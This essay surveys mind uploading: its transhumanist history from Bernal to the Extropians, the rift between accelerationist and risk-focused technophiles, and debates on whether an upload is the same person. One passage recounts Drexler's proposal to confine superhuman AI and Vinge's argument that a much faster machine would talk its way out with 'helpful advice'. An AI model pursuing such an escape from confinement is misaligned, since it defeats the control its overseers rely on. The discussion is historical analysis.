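# Survival by mind uploading, and the divide between benefit-focused and risk-focused technophiles

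## What uploading is and what the technophiles disagree about

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to another physical medium, usually a computer. Nobody has done it. Its most persistent advocates are transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Many of the best-known advocates of fast AI development, and many of its best-known opponents, come from the transhumanist movement. Both groups hope for much the same long-run future, in which nobody has to die and minds grow far more capable than today's, but they disagree about how fast it is safe to move towards it.

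In January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum where transhumanists debated the future in the late 1990s, met online to resume the debate. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that the philosopher Max More stressed the risk of not using artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once promoted superhuman AI and now campaigns against it, maintained that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The reporter, who places himself firmly in the pro-AI camp, heard the same people discussing the same issues as 25 years earlier.

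The AI companies also have roots in these arguments. In a post on 3 February 2023, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with interesting "many of us" in AGI, helping the laboratory DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had already publicly blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming demise, so the compliment was also a retort and may overstate Yudkowsky's role.

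### Transhumanism, uploading and superintelligence

Humanity+, the transhumanist movement's membership organisation, publishes *What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ that transhumanists first compiled in 1998 and 1999 and have revised since. Its definition of transhumanism is based on one that More wrote in 1990. It defines transhumanism as the movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition", especially through technologies that would eliminate ageing and enhance human capacities, and also as the study of those technologies' potential benefits and dangers. The contributors include More, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Much of the text dates from the early 2000s (it mentions a supercomputer due in 2005), so it is a better guide to what transhumanists agreed on at the time than to the state of any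 technology.

Humanity+ holds that death should be voluntary. It defends the freedom to extend one's life indefinitely and a right to euthanasia with informed consent. It adds that people are not disposable, and that it would be wrong to let existing people die to replace them with better ones.

In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) writes that the movement's core is the claim that the mind reduces to information, which a machine could process as well as a brain does. He reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which aims to enhance the living body, and "silicon-based" transhumanism, which focuses on mind, consciousness and superintelligence. Uploading belongs to the silicon side. A person can want a much longer healthy life without wanting to leave the body.

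Advocates have proposed two main methods. In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians would record the structure of a brain, usually destroying the brain in the process, and run the record on a computer. In gradual replacement, they would replace the brain's parts with artificial equivalents one by one while the person stayed awake, as in the operation the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined in the 1980s.

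Scan-and-copy would produce a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Engineers could test the emulation by comparing its behaviour with the original's. Calling the same process "uploading" adds the claim that the person has moved to the computer, which philosophers dispute.

The recording would have to be very detailed. Humanity+ lists the pattern of connections among 100 billion or so neurons (the connectome), the strength of each connection and its stability over time, and perhaps the levels of hormones and other chemicals that act on the brain more widely. Because even a perfect map would be static, neuroscientists would also need a working model of how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how it changes as the brain learns. The upload would then need a fast computer and some contact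 with the world, through a robot body or a simulated one. Humanity+ considers this last requirement easy compared with the others.

An upload would not age, and a back-up copy could replace it after an accident, so its life could in principle last as long as the universe. On a computer a thousand times faster than a brain, it would also experience a thousand times as much in a day. Humanity+ also notes that uploads could multiply by copying themselves, and that resources would soon run short unless someone regulated the copying. Not every transhumanist wants to upload. Many say their choice would depend on the conditions and the alternatives, and some doubt that uploading will ever be possible.

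Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. *What is Transhumanism?* divides it into a weak form and a strong one. A human mind running at high speed would be weakly superintelligent, so uploading is one possible route to superintelligence. Strong superintelligence would be better in kind as well as faster. Speeding up a dog's brain would never give it the equivalent of a human intellect, and some kinds of thinking may likewise be beyond a human brain at any speed.

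### Three senses of "singularity"

Transhumanists often call the coming break in history the singularity. The word causes confusion because people use it for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three of them and distinguished a core claim from a stronger one in each.

**Accelerating change** is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's sense of the term. On this view, new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so each century brings more change than the one before. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Humanity+ applies this method to computer hardware. It estimates that the brain performs about 10^17 instructions per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second per connection and 10 computer instructions per signal. The supercomputer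 due in 2005 was expected to perform about 2 × 10^14. Closing that 500-fold gap takes nine doublings, or thirteen to fourteen years at 18 months per doubling. This dates only the hardware, and Humanity+ concedes that the software is harder to date.

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term "singularity", used it to mean that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version of this claim is that nobody can foresee any of that future, because predicting what a greater mind would do requires being at least as clever. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But the example doesn't fully support the strong claim, because a spectator who can't guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess who will win.

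The statistician I. J. Good described an **intelligence explosion** in 1965, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology in turn produces greater intelligence, each generation of minds designs a cleverer one. The strong claim depends on a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Here the threshold concerns *k*, the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If *k* is even slightly above 1, the sum has no limit, and progress surges until it meets the limits of physics. Nothing in the argument establishes the value of *k*, which depends on how hard the next improvement is.

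Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the horizon thesis that no forecast can hold beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the explosion thesis that machines would by then be driving progress much faster than the old trend.

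Anyone judging the danger has to choose among these senses. If change merely accelerates, trouble should come in stages, and people can correct mistakes between stages, though with less and less time. In an explosion, a single system might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone had finished examining it, and its makers might get only one attempt at giving it the right goals. The horizon thesis alone supports neither alarm nor confidence, and Humanity+ observes that unpredictability does not imply abrupt change.

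Altman's use of the word "singularity" shows why it matters which sense is meant. After he published "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least fairly slow, take-off. He was writing about researchers who use AI to help them build better AI, some of whom reported being two or three times as productive as before, and he distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. He also raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month, which would not be gentle in the ordinary sense. In July 2026 he said that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is accelerating change. A listener who thought he meant Good's intelligence explosion would have found the announcement far more alarming.

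### A difference of priority

A technophile is someone who expects and wants radical technological change. Benefit-focused technophiles believe that delaying or forgoing the technology is the greater danger. Risk-focused technophiles also want the technology but believe that avoiding catastrophe must come before speed.

*What is Transhumanism?* contains arguments for both positions. About 150,000 people die every day, or just over a million a week, and Humanity+ concludes that each week's delay in life extension leads to a million avoidable premature deaths. That figure favours the case for haste, because it counts deaths from every cause and assumes that a week lost now postpones the remedy by a full week. Humanity+ also discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. It considers it "unduly optimistic" to put the probability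 of such a disaster, before people have the chance to become posthuman, below 20 per cent. It admits that any estimate is largely subjective, and this one covers engineered diseases, nuclear war and destructive nanotechnology as well as AI.

Uploading connects the two numbers. If people can defeat death, those who die just before the remedy arrives lose an indefinite life rather than a few years, so delay leads to deaths that could have been prevented. But if the technology can kill everyone, rushing it could kill even the people the remedy would have saved. The technologies also overlap. Humanity+ thinks that gradually replacing a whole brain would almost certainly require nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with atomic precision. It expects superintelligence to speed up the development of nanotechnology, and it lists both among the gravest threats. So a person who hopes to upload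 within an ordinary lifetime has a personal reason to want superintelligence soon, even though it may kill them. Philosophers have since tried to calculate how much delay a given gain in safety is worth to people now alive.

People who worry about risk may still want some technologies sooner. Humanity+ proposed "differential technological development", which meant delaying harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. It favoured developing superintelligence quickly, because a superintelligence could help to control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not help to control a superintelligence. Someone in the early 2000s could therefore put risk first and still want AI quickly, provided its builders could make it friendly to humans.

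The technophiles also disagree partly about facts. Guillaume Verdon, who originated "effective accelerationism", gives an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability", according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Someone who believes that doesn't have to weigh AGI's benefits against this risk. More's argument from ageing is harder to answer, because it has some force even for someone who accepts that the danger is real.

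The Truthdig essay calls the disagreement a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, its author would put the accelerationists about an inch from the longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future and fear that AGI could prevent their existence. The author criticizes both groups and helped coin a single label for the beliefs they share, so their closeness on the map partly reflects the author's own thesis. The placement seems about right for the future the two groups hope for, but it is a poor guide to what they recommend, since Verdon wants to speed up work on AGI and Yudkowsky wants to ban it.

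Many people fit neither camp neatly. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2002 he published a paper on the ways humanity might go extinct. Altman runs a company that races to build AGI but has also argued for government regulation of such projects, which, in Truthdig's view, puts him partly in the safety camp. Yudkowsky changed sides. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled growing up with clear lines between good guys and bad guys. A major influence when he was nine was a book by Jerry Pournelle that argued against people who predicted famine and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence.

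### People outside the dispute

Among the critics who never shared the hope, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, comes closest to rejecting the technology itself. In a 2000 article, he urged researchers to give up work on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because some future uses were too dangerous. Transhumanists replied that a worldwide ban was unrealistic, and that attempting one would delay the defences and weaken whoever obeyed it.

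Sceptics doubt the premises. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* finds Yudkowsky's views preposterous, as he does the resurrection of Jesus, though smart people believe in both. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes a "religious schism" among AI engineers between one sect that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike forces. It traces both to science fiction and complains that their battle has pushed practical questions to the margins. Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, often make the same complaint. A writer in Prospect also regards the ideas shared by doomers and accelerationists as deeply problematic, but thinks that their debate makes little sense to anyone who does not understand those ideas.

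The policies people support are an unreliable sign of which group they belong to. At the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that defied it. He and Joy would both halt a line of research, Joy because he wants to forgo the technology and Yudkowsky because he thinks nobody can build it safely with present methods. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence impossible and an accelerationist who thinks it harmless can also oppose the same regulation, though they expect different futures.

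## How survival without the body became a programme, 1929–1997

### From a living brain to a stored record

The British physicist J. D. Bernal published a detailed plan for living without a body in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), before electronic computers existed. He complained that a civilised worker's limbs were mere parasites, which took nine-tenths of the energy in his food and contributed little to the mental work he lived by. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane hoped to improve people by controlling heredity, but Bernal thought this would be slow and could not overcome the limits of flesh and blood. He preferred surgery, though he asked readers to take his account of it as a fable.

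Bernal imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck, or whose body wears out beyond repair, and who must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons could keep his brain alive on fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog. Since a brain with no link to the world would be as good as dead, the surgeons would also connect its nerves to instruments, which Bernal thought feasible because nerve impulses are electrical. The brain would float in fluid inside a short, rigid cylinder, supplied by an artificial heart, lung and gut, and its nerves would operate telescopes, microphones and a set of limbs like a crustacean's. Bernal thought this might become the normal last stage of life, after 60 to 120 years of dancing, poetry and love-making in the original body.

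The cylinder would only postpone death, by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, because the brain cells would still die eventually. Bernal therefore proposed wiring brains together into a compound mind. As older members died, new ones would replace them, and the group would already share the memories of the dead. He also expected people to replace living brain cells with synthetic ones without breaking the continuity of consciousness. This is gradual replacement in outline, although Bernal asserted the continuity in half a sentence, without argument.

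Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of coming true, and he did not expect it to include everyone. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, might transform themselves while the rest, prosperous and docile, let them do so until it was too late to object. The altered people might then reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence, or move into space and keep the Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know it. The strongest restraint he could see was the scientists' own sense of solidarity with other people, which he expected to weaken. Even so, he did not recommend holding back. He thought greater wisdom would never reduce the dangers, because people who know more also dare more, and he regarded such daring as the essence of life.

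A newspaper review, *The Man of the Future*, called Bernal's book "briskly dogmatic and provocative". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, science-fiction writers drew on it for decades, some without knowing it. But the book offered nothing to a reader who was ill in 1929, because Bernal's physiologist survives his broken neck only if the surgery already exists.

Robert Ettinger found a way round that condition in *The Prospect of Immortality*, the 1962 book that launched cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) summarises his reasoning. Chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, and medicine keeps improving, so someone whom today's doctors cannot save should be stored in liquid nitrogen until doctors can repair both the freezing damage and the original cause of death. Ettinger thus turned a forecast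 about the distant future into something a living person could arrange. Physics Today's *Physics and Life Prolongation* makes the same argument but adds that it depends on reliable methods of freezing, storage and revival, which nobody yet had. Christianity Today's column *Current Religious Thought Cryonics and Orthodoxy*, by contrast, described this "limited kind of immortality" as already a reality.

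Few people signed up for cryonics. Bostrom recounts that two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and that the public learned at about the same time how badly ice crystals damage cells. The two organisations offering a full service when he wrote, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, date from the 1970s. They infuse the body with chemicals that suppress ice, which reduces the damage, but patients would still need some future method of repair.

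George M. Martin, who studied ageing at the University of Washington, proposed a form of survival that might not require reviving the brain. In a 1971 article in *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*, he assumed that scientists would one day be able to "read out" the information stored in brains preserved by cold and transfer it to computers far more capable than neurons. The people whose brains were read would join a family of "post-somatic" hybrids, beings who had left the body behind. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) reprints the central passage. Cold storage was the "interim solution" of Martin's title. He admitted that the ultimate solution was pure science fiction, but he based the case for starting anyway on two articles of faith, that science would go on growing and that humanity would not destroy itself in the meantime. He thought the second required a good deal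 more optimism.

Prisco's claim that this was the first uploading proposal is true only if fiction doesn't count. Readers of his post pointed out that Arthur C. Clarke had used the idea some years earlier, without going into detail. Martin's contribution was to separate the information in the brain from the organ itself. Bernal and Ettinger both wanted to keep a particular brain going, whereas Martin needed the brain only until someone had copied its contents, though he did not explain how they would do it.

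### Moravec's operation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a procedure for mind uploading in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained why he rejected the alternatives. Genetic engineers could design better humans, but these would still be made of protein, with neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. He called such a superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". A surgeon could also move a human brain into a robot body, roughly as Bernal had proposed, but Moravec objected that this would leave the biggest handicap in place, the brain's limited and fixed intelligence.

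In his own operation, the patient is awake, with the skull anaesthetised and a computer standing by. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand on the surface of the brain. Instruments in the hand scan the first few millimetres, using magnetic resonance to build a three-dimensional chemical map and tiny antennas to pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a comprehensive knowledge of human brain structure to write a program that models the top layer of tissue. The computer runs the program on the same inputs the real tissue receives. Patient and surgeon compare the two sets of outputs on a screen, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the outputs match almost perfectly.

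The patient then gets a button. While he holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the neurons next to the modelled tissue with the program's output, so a computer does the work of a small part of his brain. He presses and releases the button several times and should feel no difference. Once he is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the layer, which no longer affects anything, and suctions out the cells. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer, whose simulation communicates with the first one and with the remaining brain tissue.

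Eventually the skull is empty and the surgeon's hand rests deep in the brainstem. The patient has not lost consciousness or even his train of thought. When the surgeon lifts the hand out, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and for a moment the patient experiences only quiet and darkness. The surgeon then connects the computer to a new body in the style and colour the patient has chosen, and the patient opens his eyes.

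The button is the patient's main evidence that all is well, but it tests only the simulation. If the simulation is accurate, the rest of the brain receives the signals it would have received anyway, so the patient will report no change whether or not he has survived. Showing that he has survived requires a separate argument, which Moravec based on the view that a person is a pattern and a process rather than a particular piece of matter.

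Moravec, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, described a version in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons instead of whole layers. A brain of 100 billion neurons has a billion such clumps, and a patient testing one every second would need about 32 years to test them all, so the surgeon would have to do nearly all the checking. Moravec offered other methods "for the squeamish", including a single scan without surgery and a portable computer that watches its owner for decades, learns to imitate him, and takes over his life when he dies. These methods differ greatly in how much of the brain they record, and the portable computer might record only behaviour. Enthusiasts remembered the surgery best. In the retelling in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, the surgeon has a manipulator that branches into billions of tiny fingers.

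Moravec also estimated how powerful the computer receiving the mind would have to be. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied by 10,000 and arrived at 10 trillion instructions a second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected supercomputers to reach that figure in a little over twenty years and personal computers in forty. The later estimate in *What is Transhumanism?* is 10,000 times higher, which would add about 27 years at the same rate of progress.

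### Machine descendants

Moravec thought that machines would overtake people whether or not anyone uploaded. He compared the machines of his day to insects and expected them to retrace the evolution of animal minds, match human minds, and then design cleverer successors. He called them our progeny. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for The New Yorker, Leithauser (1989) took him to be asking readers to add machines to the tree of life as a new branch.

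He saw the succession itself as culture breaking free of its slow biological roots, not as a loss, and thought only "human chauvinists" would prefer a being for keeping more of the old human limitations. But the prospect of missing it bothered him. People hoped to live long enough to spend aeons exploring the universe, and he found it "disappointing" to think that their artificial progeny would upstage them. A long life, he thought, would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby-talk. So he valued uploading at least as much for letting people keep up with the machines as for letting them avoid death.

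But by his own account, the people who kept up would not remain themselves for long. Uploads would copy and merge memories, including other people's, and would find it hard to refuse knowledge and skills better than their own. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences," he wrote. His forecast ends in a single civilisation that spreads outward from the sun and turns lifeless matter into mind. *After Life* does not discuss hostile machines, or what would happen to everyone if the machines arrived before the surgery. Someone who shared his affection for the progeny could overlook that question more easily than someone who mainly wanted to stay alive.

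### The Extropians

In the 1970s and 1980s people with such hopes mostly belonged to separate groups devoted to subjects such as cryonics, life extension or space colonisation. According to Bostrom, the Extropians brought many of them together. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. "Extropy" was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency towards disorder. More had moved to California from Britain and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

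More drew up five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last, the idea that free individuals produce a good order without anyone planning it, gave the movement its libertarian leaning. More later distanced himself from that element and replaced it with "open society", which opposed authoritarian control and favoured spreading power widely. Bernal, who also hoped people would leave the body behind, was on the political left. He had expected his independent scientists to flourish under a future Soviet state and doubted that capitalism would tolerate them.

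Cryonics helps to explain how the Extropians thought about death. More himself later became president of Alcor. Anyone who accepts Ettinger's argument regards a frozen corpse as a patient whose injuries nobody can repair yet, which makes death a problem for engineers. Their low opinion of caution follows fairly directly, because on this view people die when progress is delayed. A movement that made optimism a principle was likely to see hesitation as a failing. The Extropians also distrusted regulation, the usual instrument of caution, on libertarian grounds.

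The mailing list probably mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom reports that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and that posts on such lists varied enormously in quality, though the best were well ahead of anything in print. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association partly to give the movement more academic respectability than critics had seen in the earlier groups, so his account of those groups is not neutral. The regulars he remembered as thoughtful included Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student, Hal Finney, and Robin Hanson, who was working out the economics of a society of uploads. Some of them took part in a mailing-list debate in September 1998, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves fifteen of the posts. Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans any better than insects understand people. Vernor Vinge, whose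 idea they were discussing, joined in nine days later, and so did Yudkowsky, who then still wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible.

### Promise and danger in Drexler and Vinge

K. Eric Drexler made the case for molecular manufacturing, or atom-by-atom nanotechnology, while also writing about its dangers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book-length account of the subject, he argued that the technology was feasible and began to work out the strategic problems it would cause. Bostrom writes that a mature form of it might cure most disease and ageing, repair cryonics patients, make space travel affordable, and rapidly produce vast arsenals of weapons. In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, also founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe introduction. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley denied that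 non-biological assemblers of this kind were possible. Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, which left open how hard the machines would be to build.

Drexler also expected superhuman AI and considered it a threat. He proposed that engineers confine the machine with rules or physical barriers, so that people could inspect its results before using them. This account of his proposal comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* by Vinge (1993), a critic who thought confinement would fail.

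Vinge presented the 1993 paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He had first written about the singularity in print ten years earlier, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of history approaching "some essential singularity", though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

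Vinge's subtitle was *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. For Ettinger and Martin, survival had meant living on after one's own death, but Vinge meant the survival of humanity alongside minds greater than its own, and he considered extinction a real possibility. He could also imagine an outcome worse than extinction, in which minds of roughly human ability served as components of larger ones. Some of these components would be so single-minded that people of his day would have put them in a mental hospital.

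He first considered that the singularity might never happen. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain and progress might stall. But he thought that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that banned the work would ensure that someone else did it first.

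Vinge then argued against confining the machine, asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would have nearly two years to think for every minute of the masters' time, and Vinge argued that he would sooner or later find some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would choose the more dangerous model. In the house comparison, he assumed without separate argument that the machine would want to get out, but his objection about competition does not depend on that assumption.

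Vinge saw more promise than most people did in intelligence amplification, which means making humans cleverer by linking them more closely with computers. He thought it a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His suggestions ranged from letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments to connecting computers directly to nerves. He noted that even a link of 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. He did not want less money for AI research, because he expected each field to help the other.

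Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not. One of his reviewers had warned that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Humans had also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might turn out gentler than an enhanced human one. He therefore preferred amplification mainly because he thought it would be easier, and because it would let people take part, as Moravec had wanted uploading to do.

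Vinge described the best outcome as one in which humans become their own successors, are kind to those who stay unaltered, and live as long as the universe allows. Even this troubled him, because a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely. Without growth, it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person after a few thousand years. But when a mind that had kept growing eventually looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

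## Whether an upload would be the same person

Vinge was asking about a mind that had been changing for thousands of years. Uploading raises a similar question before the upload has changed at all. Suppose that a company scans the brain of a man called Dave without harming him. Dave goes home, and the company starts running an emulation built from the scan. The emulation has Dave's memories, recognises his friends and says that it is Dave. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) calls the man BioDave and the emulation DigiDave.

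If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, DigiDave would be the only candidate for being Dave, and the family might accept him without much thought. With BioDave still alive, anyone who calls DigiDave the same person has to explain what that means. Anyone who thinks Dave moves to the computer only if the scan kills him has to explain why his death would make DigiDave the same person.

### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

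Dave's family could ask whether DigiDave behaves like Dave, whether he is conscious, and whether he is Dave. The physicist Adrian Kent makes clear in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that answering yes to each question requires a separate premise.

DigiDave will behave like Dave if a finite list of brain features and processes accounts for everything a person does and a computer can reproduce them all. If neurons do something that no computer can calculate, the emulation will be inaccurate, and Dave's friends may notice the difference.

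For DigiDave to be conscious as well, some form of functionalism has to be true. Functionalism is the theory that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. If it is false, DigiDave could complain about a sore knee without feeling anything.

DigiDave is Dave only if psychological continuity is enough to make someone the same person over time. If something more is needed, DigiDave may be a new conscious person who is mistaken about his own past.

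Engineers could test only an upload's behaviour because, as Chalmers points out, nobody has a "consciousness meter". DigiDave could not tell whether he was Dave by searching his memory, since he would remember being Dave either way. An employer who wanted Dave's work done could ignore the questions of consciousness and identity, but Dave would survive only if all the premises were true.

### Is computation enough for consciousness?

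Biological theorists hold that only living things can be conscious, so running the right program would not be enough. They can argue that a computer simulating a brain would produce no experience, just as a computer simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet.

Chalmers accepts that simulated water is not wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation, and he argues that being conscious is too. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, or how neurons do, but he sees no difference in principle that would allow neurons to produce it and not silicon.

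In his main argument, Chalmers imagines gradually replacing the neurons of a person called Dave with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Dave's behaviour therefore stays the same, and he goes on saying that he is conscious. If the wholly artificial brain has no experience, Dave's experience must have either stopped suddenly or faded away. A sudden stop would mean that replacing one neuron, or a small part of one, ended a rich mental life. Fading would mean that at some stage Dave saw only in black and white, for example, while he functioned normally and insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe, so he concludes that Dave would stay fully conscious throughout.

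A biological theorist can answer, as with the button in Moravec's operation, that Dave would report no change regardless of what had happened to his experience. The argument then depends on how absurd it seems that someone could be so wrong about his own mind, and people who tie experience to biology may not find it absurd. Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop doubting once their friends and relatives with artificial brain parts behave normally. He is probably right, but they would stop doubting even if their doubts were correct.

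In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber calls the functionalist view of gradual replacement orthodox but still disputed. He notes that on the biological accounts of Ned Block and John Searle, the mental life of someone undergoing gradual replacement would probably not continue seamlessly.

### Pattern identity

If DigiDave is conscious, an argument that Moravec set out in 1986, before he published *Mind Children*, implies that DigiDave is also Dave. Moravec rejected a view he called "body identity", on which a person is the stuff of a particular body and lasts only as long as that stuff does. On that view, DigiDave is wrong to believe he is Dave. Moravec held instead to "pattern identity". He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." His imagined surgery relies on this view.

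He supported this with an analogy. The message "I am not jelly" travelled from his brain through a keyboard and wiring into many printed books, and he thought it most useful to say that there was still only one message. Changing it to "I am not peanut butter" would create a second message, but burning a single book would destroy neither. He thought that a machine that dismantled a traveller and rebuilt him elsewhere from new atoms would likewise have transported him, and that if two receivers picked up the machine's signal, both people who stepped out would be the traveller.

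Moravec allowed for the fact that a person, unlike a printed sentence, keeps changing. Two running copies diverge, and after a while he counted them as two people. On this view, nobody dies if BioDave is killed at the instant of the scan, because DigiDave can still do and think everything that Dave might have done and thought, but killing BioDave a year later is murder. The loss grows with the time since the scan, so a recent back-up should comfort a person in danger. Moravec expected people to go on fearing death anyway, and compared this to fear of flying, an instinct that no longer fits the facts.

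But Dave would also change over a year if nobody had scanned him, so if a changed process is a new person, he does not survive an ordinary year. To avoid this, Moravec has to allow that a process can change and still be the same person. Then BioDave and DigiDave have both developed from Dave, and both have a claim to be him. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so BioDave would have to be DigiDave, even though one is asleep at home while the other is talking to engineers.

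Moravec took the idea further than many people who hope to upload would want. A programmer can rewrite a program so that it reaches the same results by quite different steps, and Moravec thought a simulated person would survive this. He then asked whether the person needed a computer at all. If a complete description of Dave already implies all his future experiences, perhaps they are as real to him when nobody runs the description. Moravec said he was not prepared to take this thought further. If it were right, Dave would gain nothing from the company switching the computer on.

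Some philosophers frame the question in terms of types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token. Mark Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that uploading loses the token, but argues that it saves the type and that this may be worth the loss. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel. The leading theories of personal identity treat the mind as a particular, concrete thing, so he thinks they rule out uploading. BioDave could agree with Walker that the type survives and still object to being the token that is destroyed.

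### One past, two futures

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley have each defended branching identity, which drops the assumption that a person can have only one future. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, describe it as the idea that a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims on their common ancestor. On this view, an uploaded person named Dave would continue as both the biological BioDave and the digital DigiDave, although those two would not be the same person as each other.

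This view gives BioDave more protection than Moravec's does. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some supporters of the view believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one would be a death. Killing BioDave the morning after the scan would then be homicide, even though Dave lives on in DigiDave. Other advocates of emulation think identity lies mainly in memories, and might allow someone to delete a branch as long as its memories survived elsewhere.

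Derek Parfit questioned whether identity is what people should care about. His book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses teletransportation rather than uploading, but Chalmers says that his own reasoning is largely an extension of Parfit's. In one of Parfit's cases, surgeons move the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, where both keep working. The two people who wake up cannot both be the original, since they are two separate people, and neither has the better claim. But it would be strange to say that the original has died. Wiley and Koene point out that when surgeons remove half of an epileptic patient's brain, the doctors and the family say without hesitation that the patient survived. It is hard to see how the patient could be worse off if the other half survived too.

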